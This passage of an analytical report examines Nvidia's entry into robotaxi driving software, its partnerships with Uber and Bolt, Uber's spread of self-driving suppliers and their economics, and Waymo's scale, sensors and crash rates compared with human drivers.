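If the claim refers to data-centre computing, it is true of Tesla, but the only support for it in Waymo's case is Huang's word. It would be false for Tesla if it referred to the computer in the car, and false for Waymo, Tesla and Zoox if it referred to the driving software. Veloso's account of Nvidia's customers also omits Waymo and Baidu, which runs one of China's largest robotaxi services, and a reader would need both names to check the word "every". Nvidia clearly supplies many companies in this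 industry, but none of the programmes Veloso mentions is already a commercial robotaxi service driven by Nvidia's software, so the claim is not evidence about the product that Uber has chosen.

### One per cent of revenue

Automotive sales made up about 1% of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. NVIDIA (2026) reported $2.3 billion from automotive and $193.7 billion from data centres, out of a total of $215.9 billion. Automotive revenue rose 39% over the year, but in the final quarter it was only 6% higher than a year earlier, while data-centre revenue was 75% higher.

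Investors can no longer track NVIDIA's automotive revenue separately. In NVIDIA's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in May, finance chief Colette Kress said the company would count cars in a new category called Edge Computing, along with PCs, games consoles, workstations, robots and radio base stations. This category took in $8.2 billion in the quarter that ended in October, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). NVIDIA reported that data centres took in $107.6 billion that quarter, so every two days they earned as much as the automotive business did in the last full year for which NVIDIA published a figure.

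On the May call, Kress also said that "physical AI", Nvidia's term for AI in machines such as cars and robots, had brought in more than $9 billion in revenue over twelve months, then immediately discussed the Uber partnership. That is almost four times the last annual automotive figure, and the two periods overlap by nine months, so most of the $9 billion must come from outside the old automotive line, and the total shouldn't be read as robotaxi income.

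Future growth explains only part of Nvidia's interest. The company cites a projection that the world robotaxi market will reach $400 billion by 2035, with more than six million commercial vehicles. At the pace of its October quarter, Nvidia's data-centre business already sells more than $400 billion a year. A tenth of the projected robotaxi market, $40 billion, would be less than half of that quarter's data-centre sales.

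### What the software adds

The software can still make commercial sense for Nvidia, partly because it helps sell its hardware. A carmaker with no driving software has little use for a robotaxi computer. When Nvidia can supply the software too, that carmaker becomes a possible customer for Thor chips, and training and testing the software for new cities creates more demand for data-centre computing.

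Selling the whole system also gives Nvidia some protection against losing customers. Tesla replaced Nvidia's car computer once it had the engineers to design its own, and Waymo has described its own chips too. Companies that write their own driving software know what they need from a chip, which makes them the most likely to leave. A carmaker that relies on Nvidia for the software would have to replace the entire system to leave.

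Software can also bring in money after the car is sold. Ola Källenius, the chief executive of Mercedes, said in 2023 that Mercedes paid a heavily subsidised price for Nvidia's chip and that the two companies shared revenue from the features it made possible. A robotaxi drives all day for paying passengers, so a charge per mile or a share of the fare could be worth more than the sale of a chip. Uber and Nvidia have published no such terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the March plan works this way.

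Nvidia can easily afford to wait for the answer. It spent $18.5 billion on research and development in the fiscal year to January 2026, eight times its automotive revenue, and still made an operating profit of $130 billion. A startup that sells driving software has to keep raising money until its cars earn some. But Nvidia could also drop the business without much financial harm. Huang, who promoted self-driving cars for years, has stepped down as chief executive, and Kress is interim chief executive, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). A permanent successor may not give such a small business the same priority.

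Carmakers buy a whole driving system mainly to avoid the cost of developing one. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, its robotaxi company, and stopped funding the robotaxi work in December 2024. A supplier can spread such costs over many brands. But a carmaker that buys the system gives up control of the most important part of a robotaxi, and has little to set its cars apart from others that run the same software.

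Lucid has avoided relying on a single supplier of driving software. It builds cars for Nuro's software in Uber's American programme, has chosen Nvidia's software for models of its own, and will build cars for Nvidia's software in Europe. Carmakers can also buy a Level 4 system from Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes its own chips and software, and Volkswagen uses that system for robotaxis. Even so, Nvidia's June 2026 release on Hyperion called Nvidia "the only company offering a level 4-ready platform" for the global car industry.

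### Selling to competitors

Nvidia's driving software now competes with software from companies that buy its computers. Nuro and Wayve both build on Nvidia hardware and want their software in the robotaxis that Uber and the carmakers deploy, so either may lose a contract to Nvidia.

The conflict could hurt those customers. A software company that builds on a new chip usually has to tell the chipmaker what it needs and when it plans to launch, which would help a competitor. Nvidia could also give its own engineers earlier access to new hardware, or offer carmakers a discount for taking its software and computer together. There is no public evidence that it has done any of this to Nuro or Wayve. But neither company can easily check, and replacing Nvidia's computer would mean adapting and retesting much of its software.

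Nvidia says its driving platform is open. Counterpoint Research names Avride, May Mobility, Momenta, Nuro, Pony.ai, Wayve and WeRide as companies that can run their own driving software on it. On the May earnings call, Huang described Nvidia's approach to data centres as "full stack, but still open", and the company sells its car products in the same way. In its June release, Nvidia promoted Autobrains, Uber's partner in Munich, whose software will also drive VinFast cars in Southeast Asia. Nvidia even published a comment from Autobrains' founder, Igal Raichelgauz, that self-driving cars will not spread widely if they depend on one model for every situation.

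Nvidia has good reason to keep its platform open to rival software. It earns money on the computer whoever writes the software, and it would lose those sales if it drove customers to another chipmaker. It also took part in funding rounds for Wayve in 2024 and Nuro in 2025, so it gains if they succeed. Still, a technically open platform does not guarantee rivals equal prices, support or access to new chips. The June release also lists Nvidia's own DRIVE AV software among Hyperion's components, so rival software would replace something Nvidia already includes, and carmakers will hear about both from the same sales team.

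This conflict threatens Tesla less, since it has its own car computer. When Huang presented Alpamayo in January 2026, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied on X that Nvidia might put competitive pressure on Tesla in five or six years, and probably later. He argued that software that more or less works takes several years to become much safer than a human driver, because the rare situations are so hard. Established carmakers, he said, then need several more years to build the cameras and computers into their cars in large numbers.

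The first step fits what Nvidia has shown so far, since its California permit still requires a safety driver. The second step applies better to private cars than to robotaxis, because Uber could open a first service in Los Angeles with a few hundred suitable cars, without waiting for a carmaker to redesign millions of vehicles. Musk also has an obvious interest in persuading Tesla's investors that the competition is far away. If Uber and Nvidia run driverless cars in 28 cities by 2028, his estimate will have been wrong by several years.

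### Bolt and its 25,000 Lucids

Lucid and Bolt, an Estonian ride-hailing company that competes with Uber across Europe, announced a partnership on 17 September 2026. Bolt aims to put at least 25,000 self-driving Lucids into major European cities, according to the company statement in Europa Press' *Lucid y Bolt se asocian para desarrollar e implementar movilidad autónoma* (2026). The cars were to use Nvidia's Hyperion, but the companies did not say who would write the driving software, and Bolt said it would bring in partners later.

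Bolt chose Nvidia on 21 October, Lambert reported. The cars will run Nvidia's full driving software, the Alpamayo Stack. The two companies will adapt it to European driving, and Bolt also plans to put it into other carmakers' vehicles. Within five weeks, a customer for Nvidia's computer had become a customer for its software, as Nvidia's business case intended.

The cars that reach Madrid in 2027 will at first collect data to develop and test the software, not carry passengers, although the headline of El Español's *Bolt entra en la guerra del taxi autónomo en Madrid* (2026) described a service starting that year. Even the data collection needs regulatory approval. Germany and France are due to follow. Bolt has not said which Lucid model it will use in Madrid. The September agreement centred on Lucid's new midsize platform, and the first car on that platform, the Cosmos, has been delayed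 to 2027. The 25,000 cars are therefore a target, and the software, the car and the permits are not yet ready.

It is still a firmer number than Uber has given for its own plan with Nvidia, which has no stated fleet size. The deal also shows that Uber has no exclusive claim on the software. In March, GamesBeat's *Four major car makers adopt Nvidia Drive Hyperion for high-automation self-driving cars* had already listed Bolt, Grab and Lyft as users of Hyperion, but apps that share a computer can still use different driving software. Bolt will now use the same software as Uber. Some of Uber's 28 cities are in Europe, so Nvidia's software may one day drive passengers there for both apps. What Nvidia learns from Bolt's cars in Madrid could also improve Uber's service, unless the contracts prevent it. Uber will have to compete with Bolt on price, waiting time and number of cars.

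## Why does Uber work with so many self-driving companies?

Uber once tried to write its own driving software. It started in 2015 by hiring dozens of robotics researchers in Pittsburgh, and two years later Waymo sued it over trade secrets. On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and that the safety operator had been looking at her phone. *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) links Uber's retreat to the crash and the lawsuit. Uber resumed testing, but in December 2020 it handed the unit to Aurora, a self-driving startup, and invested $400 million in the startup as part of the deal.

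Uber now relies on other companies for self-driving cars. By November 2026 it had agreements with more than a dozen robotaxi makers, according to AiSeek's *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests in Four Bay Area Cities* (2026). Nvidia is one of many suppliers, and Uber also plans to offer other companies' robotaxis in the first two cities of the Nvidia plan.

### Riders, peaks and bargaining power

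In August 2026, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, argued in *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026) that a robotaxi business needs riders, dispatch, depots, charging, finance, insurance and a working relationship with each city, as well as good driving software. Uber's greatest strength is its riders. About 215 million people a month used its services in the third quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026), so a robotaxi company that joins Uber doesn't have to persuade the public to download a new app.

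More riders should keep each car busier. On Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Khosrowshahi said that daily trips per robotaxi on the app are often in the mid-20s to low 30s.

Another part of the argument is that human drivers can cover peaks in demand. Suppose a city needs 300 cars on a Tuesday afternoon and 1,000 on a Saturday night. A robotaxi company that relies on its own app can buy 1,000 cars and leave 700 of them parked on Tuesday, or buy 300 and turn riders away on Saturday. On Uber's app, 300 robotaxis could work steadily all week while human drivers supply the other 700 cars on Saturday night. Drivers own their cars, so Uber pays nothing for those vehicles when they aren't in use. Khosrowshahi calls this combination "a hybrid future", and Lyft's chief executive, David Risher, makes the same case for a "hybrid network", according to Smart Cities Dive. Both run companies that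 depend on human drivers, so both would benefit if investors accepted the argument.

Uber also wants its suppliers to compete. On the August call, Khosrowshahi said Uber did not want to depend on one partner and had time to create "a competitive playing field with attractive commercials", meaning good terms for Uber. If only one company can drive passengers safely around Los Angeles, it can set the terms or sell rides itself, but if five can, each needs Uber's riders more than Uber needs any one of them.

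Khosrowshahi expects several self-driving companies to succeed, and compares driving software with AI models. He wrote that several leading models emerged, along with open ones that anyone can use, although many people had expected a single model to dominate. The comparison has a weakness for Uber, because the biggest AI developers reach many of their users through their own apps, and Waymo is doing the same with rides. Khosrowshahi accepts that some robotaxi companies will run their own apps, but he expects them to put cars on Uber's as well, to find more riders and fill idle hours.

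### The partners in December 2026

In late 2025, Uber's finance chief told investors that self-driving technology was "solved" and that the next phase was commercial growth, according to Platform Aeronaut's conference notes, *Uber (UBER)*. The state of Uber's partnerships a year later supports the first claim less than the second.

| Partner | City on Uber's app | Status | Cars promised | Uber's money |
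|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Austin, Atlanta | Driverless | No total given | Not disclosed |
| Motional, owned by Hyundai | Las Vegas | Driverless | No total given | Not disclosed |
| WeRide, of China | Abu Dhabi | Driverless | No total given | $100 million agreed in 2025 |
| Avride | Dallas | Opened with an operator in 2025 | Up to 500 | Part of a package of up to $375 million |
| Wayve | London | Licensed to carry passengers with an operator | Up to 15 for a one-year trial | Shareholder |
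| Wayve, with Nissan | Tokyo | Pilot planned for late 2026 | No total given | As above |
| Nuro and Lucid | San Francisco Bay Area | Driverless tests, no public rides | 20,000 to 35,000 | $300 million in Lucid in 2025; stake in Nuro |
| Nvidia | Los Angeles, San Francisco | Planned for 2027 | No total given | Not disclosed |
| Rivian | San Francisco, Miami | Planned for 2028 | 10,000, with an option for 40,000 | Deal worth over $1 billion |
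| Zoox | Las Vegas | Planned | No total given | Not disclosed |
| Volkswagen | Los Angeles | Planned | No total given | Not disclosed |
| Baidu, of China | London | Planned | No total given | Not disclosed |
| Pony.ai, of China, and Verne, of Croatia | Zagreb | Planned | No total given | Not disclosed |
| Autobrains | Munich | Planned | No total given | Not disclosed |

Khosrowshahi described many of the planned launches on the August call, and S&P Global (2026) listed those with Volkswagen, Nissan and Verne. The low end of the range for Lucid's cars is Smart Cities Dive's figure for Uber's order, and the high end is Engadget's figure for Nuro's software.

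Waymo, WeRide and Motional are among at least three partners that carry the public through Uber without an operator. Motional joined only in December. Broderick (2026), in *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*, reported on 2 December that Motional was serving Uber's customers in Las Vegas with nobody at the wheel. Nuro and Lucid may be next. Moon (2026), in *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*, described them as almost ready for the public, though AiSeek puts the launch in the first quarter of 2027.

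Uber is better off with three working suppliers than one, but in December they worked in different cities. Waymo does not compete with Motional for Uber's business in Las Vegas, and neither serves Abu Dhabi through the app. Uber needs at least two driverless suppliers in the same city to get the competition Khosrowshahi wants. Zoox's arrival would give Uber two in Las Vegas. San Francisco could have three by 2028 if Nuro, Nvidia and Rivian all keep to their dates.

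### Waymo in Austin and Atlanta

Uber's partnership with Waymo is the longest test of its strategy in the United States. The two companies settled their lawsuit in 2018, signed a partnership in May 2023 and began in Phoenix, where Waymo also had its own app. In September 2024 they agreed to work more closely in Austin and Atlanta. Lung (2024) reported in *Uber and Waymo expand driverless ride service in two new major metros* that Uber would be the only app offering Waymo's cars in those cities, and would manage and dispatch a new fleet of electric Jaguars.

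Waymo supplies the cars and the driving software, and handles roadside assistance and some rider support. Uber matches cars with passengers and handles cleaning, repairs and the depots, partly through a contractor. The Austin service opened in March 2025. By then, Waymo was already selling rides through its own app in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles (Fortune, 2025). Atlanta followed in June, covering 65 square miles. Riders there could ask for a human driver instead of a driverless car (Fortune, 2025).

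Uber had about 100 Waymos in Austin in the spring of 2025 and planned to have hundreds across the two cities. It expects about 700 robotaxis from all its partners by the end of 2026, so the Waymo fleets in the two cities must still total fewer than that.

Uber CEO Dara Khosrowshahi said in 2025 that the average Waymo in Austin completed more trips a day than 99% of the city's Uber drivers. The comparison favors the car, because a robotaxi can work almost around the clock while many drivers work a few hours a day. Trips per hour would better measure how well Uber fills the cars. But a high daily count still helps a robotaxi company, which pays for the whole car whether or not it is working.

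Waymo has begun to move away from Uber. Their Phoenix partnership had ended by June 2026, after nearly three years. In July, Waymo gave notice that it would launch its own app in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028. According to TTNews' *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal*, the present fleet will stay on Uber until at least May 2028, when the current contract ends. Waymo will therefore both supply Uber and compete with it in those cities for at least four months. The Financial Times reported that Waymo was exploring ways to leave the partnership altogether.

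Waymo had already shown a preference for expanding through its own app. It had opened six more markets that way since Atlanta, the last new city it announced with Uber, according to The Next Web's *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta* (2026). Khosrowshahi said on the August call that Waymo was still a "very, very important partner" and that he expected Uber to operate with it in Austin and Atlanta through 2027.

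Uber also had complaints about Waymo, which The Next Web, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, listed as unsustainable economics, safety problems and a lack of openness about incidents. Waymo's cars had driven into flooded roads after a software recall and had illegally passed school buses in Austin. Uber said it learned about the school bus incidents from the press. These complaints come from one side of a commercial dispute, but they show a risk of dividing a robotaxi service between companies. When dozens of empty Waymos circled a cul-de-sac in Atlanta in May 2026, Waymo blamed Uber's routing. The Nvidia plan divides the work among at least three companies, so the partners will have more opportunities to blame one another.

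The notice also benefits Uber, because the end of exclusivity would let it bring other robotaxi companies into Austin and Atlanta, a spokesperson said. Until then, Uber cannot use rival suppliers to bargain with Waymo in the two American cities where their partnership operates. Waymo's cars could leave the app in mid-2028, around the time Nvidia's are supposed to be running in 28 cities, which gives Uber a strong reason to want Nvidia to succeed.

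### Ten billion dollars and 120,000 cars

In August 2026, Uber said it expected to commit more than $10 billion to robotaxis over the coming years, and that partners had committed about 120,000 vehicles to its network. Its finance chief, Balaji Krishnamurthy, said much of this money was for deals Uber had already announced.

Part of the money buys shares in companies that write driving software. Uber releases this money as the companies meet milestones, and expects in return to be among the first to get their cars. Krishnamurthy said that for each dollar Uber had invested, its partners had raised another $2.50 from other investors. The rest of Uber's money pays for depots and fleet operations and guarantees orders to carmakers. A guaranteed order makes it easier for a carmaker to justify a production line for a vehicle that has no other buyer yet.

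The sum would not pay for the whole fleet and everything else. Khosrowshahi expects a Lucid robotaxi to cost between $70,000 and $80,000. At that price, 120,000 cars would cost between $8.4 billion and $9.6 billion, leaving little for the shareholdings and depots. Other models may be cheaper, and Uber is also looking for outside investors to finance the cars. If the total of 120,000 includes the whole Rivian option, a third of those cars are ones that Uber may never order.

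This is a significant change for Uber, which grew by owning very little. Its drivers buy the cars, insure them for private use and bear the loss when demand falls. Robotaxis have no drivers, so someone else has to take on these costs. Waymo can draw on Alphabet's money, but a startup that has spent years developing software may have no money left for 10,000 cars, and a carmaker does not want to build them without a buyer. Uber therefore has to help pay for the cars if it wants many suppliers.

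Waymo increasingly enters new cities alone, which adds to the pressure on Uber. Szumski (2026), in *Uber Earnings*, a note for the research firm Morningstar, argues that partnerships in which others own the cars would suit Uber best, but expects that Waymo's solo expansion makes Uber more likely to have to finance and own robotaxis itself. Uber can afford to begin, since it had produced $10.1 billion in free cash flow over the previous twelve months, although it has also agreed to buy Delivery Hero, a food-delivery company, for $14.8 billion. The greater risk is that demand falls after Uber has paid for the cars.

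Uber also spends money on driving data. Its AV Labs team is deploying hundreds of cars with sensors to record millions of miles a month for Uber's partners. Nvidia needs recordings like these for the first phase of its plan. Uber says it is not trying to build driving software again.

Uber has been less consistent about how many cities it will reach. In November 2025 it expected robotaxis in at least 10 by the end of 2026, according to TipRanks. By April 2026 S&P Global was reporting a target of at least 15. In August Uber had robotaxis in seven cities and wrote that it was on track for "as many as 15", making 15 the maximum rather than the minimum. These totals include cities where the cars still have an operator on board.

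Uber looks unlikely to reach its target of 15 cities by the end of December. When an analyst asked about milestones in August, Khosrowshahi named launches in the Bay Area, Las Vegas, London, Tokyo and Zagreb, with "potentially more". If all five were additions to the existing seven, the total would be 12. The Nuro and Lucid launch in the Bay Area has since moved to 2027, which leaves at most 11, so Uber would need at least four other cities.

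In November Khosrowshahi forecast about 700 fully autonomous vehicles on the app by the end of 2026 and more than 2,000 by 2027, according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026). The first number is about 0.6% of the promised 120,000. If the second refers to the end of 2027, all of Uber's partners together will add roughly 1,300 cars that year, or somewhat more. That total would have to include Nvidia's cars in Los Angeles and San Francisco, the Lucids and every other new fleet, so the first Uber–Nvidia fleet will probably have hundreds of cars at most.

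The rest of Uber's business can still grow without robotaxis. In the third quarter, customers spent $59.8 billion through Uber, 20% more than a year earlier, and made 4.1 billion trips, including deliveries. Revenue rose 10% to $14.8 billion, and adjusted operating profit, before interest, tax and depreciation, rose 31% to $3 billion. But Szumski warns that a shortage of drivers outside the United States could force Uber to adopt robotaxis sooner than it would like, and on worse terms.

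Investors remain doubtful about Uber's future. Its shares fell by more than 4% on the news of Waymo's notice. They fell by as much as 6% on the day of the $10 billion announcement, according to The Next Web's *Uber says it's building "the world's largest platform for autonomous vehicles"*, although the immediate cause was a weak forecast for the next quarter.

### What happened where Waymo has its own app

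Los Angeles and San Francisco are the best places to test Uber's case, because Waymo can reach riders there without Uber. KQED (2025) reported that by October 2025 more people in San Francisco were ordering Waymos than Lyfts with human drivers. Uber could lose riders to Waymo too.

Khosrowshahi says this has not happened. In August Uber said that its "category share" was higher than a year earlier in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Phoenix, both across each city and inside the zones where robotaxis operate. Uber did not say in that statement whether the category includes rides on Waymo's own app. If it doesn't, the higher share shows only that Uber gained on Lyft.

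Uber's trip growth is better evidence. Krishnamurthy said that trips in Los Angeles and San Francisco grew much faster than in the rest of the country in the second quarter. However, these cities were also among the American markets where Uber had cut prices most, using savings from lower insurance costs in California. Lower prices attract more riders whether or not Waymo operates there, so the growth shows that Uber can hold its position while cutting prices, but not whether it could have done so at the old prices.

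Robotaxis make hundreds of thousands of trips a week, less than 0.5% of Uber's 300 million, and Khosrowshahi also uses this comparison to make the threat look small. But Uber's total includes meals delivered in Paris and motorbike rides in Brazil. Waymo's more than 500,000 weekly rides are concentrated in a few large American cities, where they can take a much larger share of the business.

Rider receipts give some support to Uber's claim that robotaxis enlarge the market. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) compared established Uber riders in Los Angeles, the Bay Area and Phoenix between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Uber trips fell at nearly the same rate among riders who adopted Waymo and those who never used it, but the adopters' total ride-hailing trips rose 11%. The simplest reading is that their Waymo rides were additional trips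 rather than replacements for Uber.

But only 268 people in the sample had taken up Waymo, and YipitData cautions that they were unusually heavy early users. They also chose to try Waymo, and some may have done so because they needed more rides, for example after starting a job across town. Without Waymo, those people might have taken more Uber trips, so the study cannot rule out that Waymo took rides Uber would otherwise have gained.

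Prices and fees show more strain. Gridwise, a company that tracks drivers' earnings, compared human-driven ride-hailing in five robotaxi cities with the rest of the country between the second quarters of 2024 and 2026. In Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, the "platform fee" is what companies such as Uber and Lyft keep from a trip. The median fee in the robotaxi cities fell from $2.61 to $2.25, while elsewhere it rose to $3.54. As a percentage, the fee changed as follows:

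| Area | Change in platform fee rate, 2024–2026 | How riders get a Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −46.3% | Waymo's app |
| Atlanta | −28.7% | Uber's app |
| Austin | −18.4% | Uber's app |
| Phoenix | −12.9% | Waymo's app; Uber's too until 2026 |
| Los Angeles | −3.3% | Waymo's app |
| Rest of the country | +6.9% | Mostly unavailable |

Figures from San Francisco are consistent with the fear that competition from Waymo is hurting Uber. The median price for riders stayed at $16.95, but Uber and Lyft's fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip, and drivers earned 16% more per quarter. The two companies may have given up part of their income to keep enough drivers and stay competitive on price.

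Direct competition from Waymo's app explains the results in the other cities less well. Fees barely fell in Los Angeles, where Waymo's app competes directly with Uber, while Atlanta had the second-largest drop even though Uber was the only app offering Waymos there. Local insurance costs, pay rules and competition between Uber and Lyft could all have affected the results, and Gridwise says that it cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in these markets. Uber's 7.6% operating margin for ride-hailing in the second quarter does not show whether robotaxis caused the decline either, because it is a worldwide figure.

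Uber has kept its riders so far, perhaps at some cost to its income per trip, but drivers may be harder to keep. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reported in October that, in Gridwise's data, Los Angeles drivers have worked less and received less pay overall since Waymo arrived. An earlier Gridwise study found that drivers in the five robotaxi cities completed 5.3% fewer trips an hour in late 2025 than a year before, compared with a fall of 2.6% nationwide, according to Quartz. In Atlanta, a drivers' union has asked politicians to restrict robotaxis, and its members report lower pay and longer waits since Waymo's launch (*Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis*, Axios, 2026). San Francisco is the exception, with higher earnings for drivers.

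Uber's hybrid network depends on these drivers. If robotaxis take the steady weekday trips, people who drive for a living will have less reason to stay, but Uber will still need them on Saturday night and may have to pay them more for those hours. Gridwise found that average bonuses in the robotaxi cities rose from $0.50 to $1.43 a trip in two years, although other incentives fell from $0.41 to $0.18. Gridwise does not know why the companies changed how they pay, but if they did it to keep drivers for peak hours, the flexibility Uber offers its robotaxi partners is already becoming more expensive.

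## How far ahead is Waymo?

Waymo began offering free driverless rides to selected members of the public in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In San Francisco, Waymo began charging in August 2023 and opened the service to anyone with its app in June 2024. In Los Angeles, it began charging in spring 2024 and opened the service to anyone with the app in November 2024. In October 2026, Nvidia could still test in California only with a safety driver.

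### San Francisco and Los Angeles

| | San Francisco Bay Area | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| First driverless rides for the public | 2022 | 2023 |
| Open to everyone | June 2024 | November 2024 |
| Cars, September 2026 | More than 1,200 | More than 900 |
| Service area, September 2026 | More than 330 square miles | More than 120 square miles |
| Driverless miles to June 2026 | 82.4 million | 67.1 million |
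| Freeway rides | Suspended in November 2026 | Suspended in November 2026 |

The fleet sizes and areas come from a Bloomberg table reproduced in *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026). The two fleets together have at least 2,100 cars, about as many as Uber expects from all its partners in 2027.

Both areas have grown since. In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five markets (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). In Los Angeles, the service now runs down the coast through Manhattan Beach and Redondo Beach to Torrance. In the Bay Area, Waymo has served San Jose's airport since late 2025 and San Francisco's since early 2026.

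A small new fleet would struggle to match this coverage. If Uber and Nvidia spread 200 cars over Waymo's September service area around San Francisco, they would have about 0.6 cars per square mile, while Waymo has more than three. Uber riders would still get a car quickly, because human drivers would fill the gaps, but few riders would get a robotaxi.

### A record month in a weak quarter

Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, its highest monthly total in the state and 50% more than in September 2025. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, took the figure from CPUC data and put it at about 51,000 rides a day. At least 2,100 cars shared those rides, so each car averaged at most about 24 a day.

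The third quarter as a whole was weaker, with 4.08 million rides, 3% fewer than in the second:

| Period in 2026 | Rides per week in California |
|---|---|
| April, the previous peak | 330,400 |
| June | About 315,000 |
| July and August | About 288,000 |
| September | About 357,000 |

The dip coincided with a pause in freeway driving. Waymo had started carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, but stopped in May 2026 after some of its cars drove into construction zones. It began gradually returning to freeways at the end of July. Without them, a trip across Los Angeles can take much longer, and some riders will choose a car with a human driver instead.

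Hubbard notes that the timing fits, but the data cannot prove that the pause caused the dip. The average ride also grew from 3.93 miles in the second quarter to 4.25 in the third. Freeways were closed to Waymo for part of both quarters, so a larger service area and airport trips may have contributed. September was only 8% above the April peak, so apart from the rebound, Waymo grew modestly in California over those five months.

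### Half a million rides a week

Waymo was providing more than half a million paid rides a week nationally by October, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). California accounts for as much as 70% of them, if September's pace is typical. Waymo looks very likely to miss its goal of one million a week by the end of 2026, because it would have to double its rides in about ten weeks.

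Sources count Waymo's cities differently. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 after Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened in September. Stumpf counts 15, as does Herger, who counts San Jose separately from San Francisco. CNN's November report, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), refers to 13 operating areas. Fleet size varies even more than the count. In September Waymo had only dozens of cars in each of Denver, San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio, so a new city may add very few rides.

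Waymo is still preparing to launch outside the United States. It is testing in London and Tokyo, and in August it announced mapping and tests with specialist drivers in Germany, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). Uber and Nvidia also intend to open in Europe and Asia, where Waymo's lead is much smaller than in California.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to Waymo's safety data page. The total covers only the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta, so it excludes miles driven in newer cities. It was up from a little over 220 million at the end of March, an increase of about 51 million in three months, or roughly 560,000 miles a day. At that rate, the fleet takes a little over two hours to drive 50,000 miles, the distance California requires in driverless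 testing before a company can apply for a deployment permit.

### Four lidars, a map and other companies' cars

The newest version of Waymo's driving system has 13 cameras, six radars and four lidars. Nvidia's Hyperion 10 has one lidar, so Waymo relies more on lidar, which works in the dark.

Waymo also relies on detailed maps. Before opening an area, it drives the streets and records lanes, kerbs, signs and crossings in three dimensions. Each car compares its sensor readings with the map to work out exactly where it is, and the map gives it the layout of a junction before its sensors can detect it. Quartz (2026) reported that the cars travel only on roads mapped in advance. Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 does not take such a map as input. In principle, that makes it cheaper to enter a new city, but Nvidia has not yet demonstrated this with a driverless service.

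The driving models are more alike. In December 2025 Waymo described a large model with a fast part that combines sensor readings and a slower part, based on Google's Gemini, that interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. Like Nvidia, Waymo trains large teacher models and distils them into smaller ones for the car. A separate layer of software checks the planned path.

Waymo buys its cars from other companies. Most are Jaguar I-Paces, which Jaguar stopped making in December 2024. The replacement is the Ojai, an electric van from Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely. It became available to all riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in August 2026, according to Washenko's *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (2026). About 300 were in service then, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026).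 Waymo plans to add a third model, based on Hyundai's Ioniq 5.

### Crash rates against human drivers

Waymo's own researchers compare its crashes with those of human drivers. They count Waymo's crashes using reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. For human drivers, they use police reports and state estimates of miles driven, counting only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets in the counties where Waymo operates.

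They then give more weight to human crash rates in the places where Waymo's cars drive most, because much of that driving is in dense districts, where crash risk is higher. They also raise the human rate for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of these are never reported to the police. They don't make this correction for crashes that cause a serious injury or set off an airbag.

| Outcome, to June 2026 | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
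|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo plots its margins of error without printing the numbers, so the intervals above are calculated from its crash counts. They allow for chance in the number of Waymo crashes but not for errors in the figures for human drivers. The first interval is the widest because it is based on about three Waymo crashes. Human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. The counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

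The benefit also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. It had only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes. A robotaxi can avoid running a red light, but it has less control over whether the driver behind it brakes in time.

Waymo's staff published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, *Traffic Injury Prevention*, in 2025, using data from 56.7 million miles of driving. The latest figures come from applying it to almost five times that distance, but they have not been peer reviewed. Waymo publishes the underlying data for others to check.

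The choice of human benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles there, against 6.71 for human drivers, a 90% reduction. In Los Angeles the rates are 0.86 and 2.49, a 65% reduction. Waymo's own rate is slightly lower in San Francisco, but the larger reduction there comes mostly from the much higher human rate.

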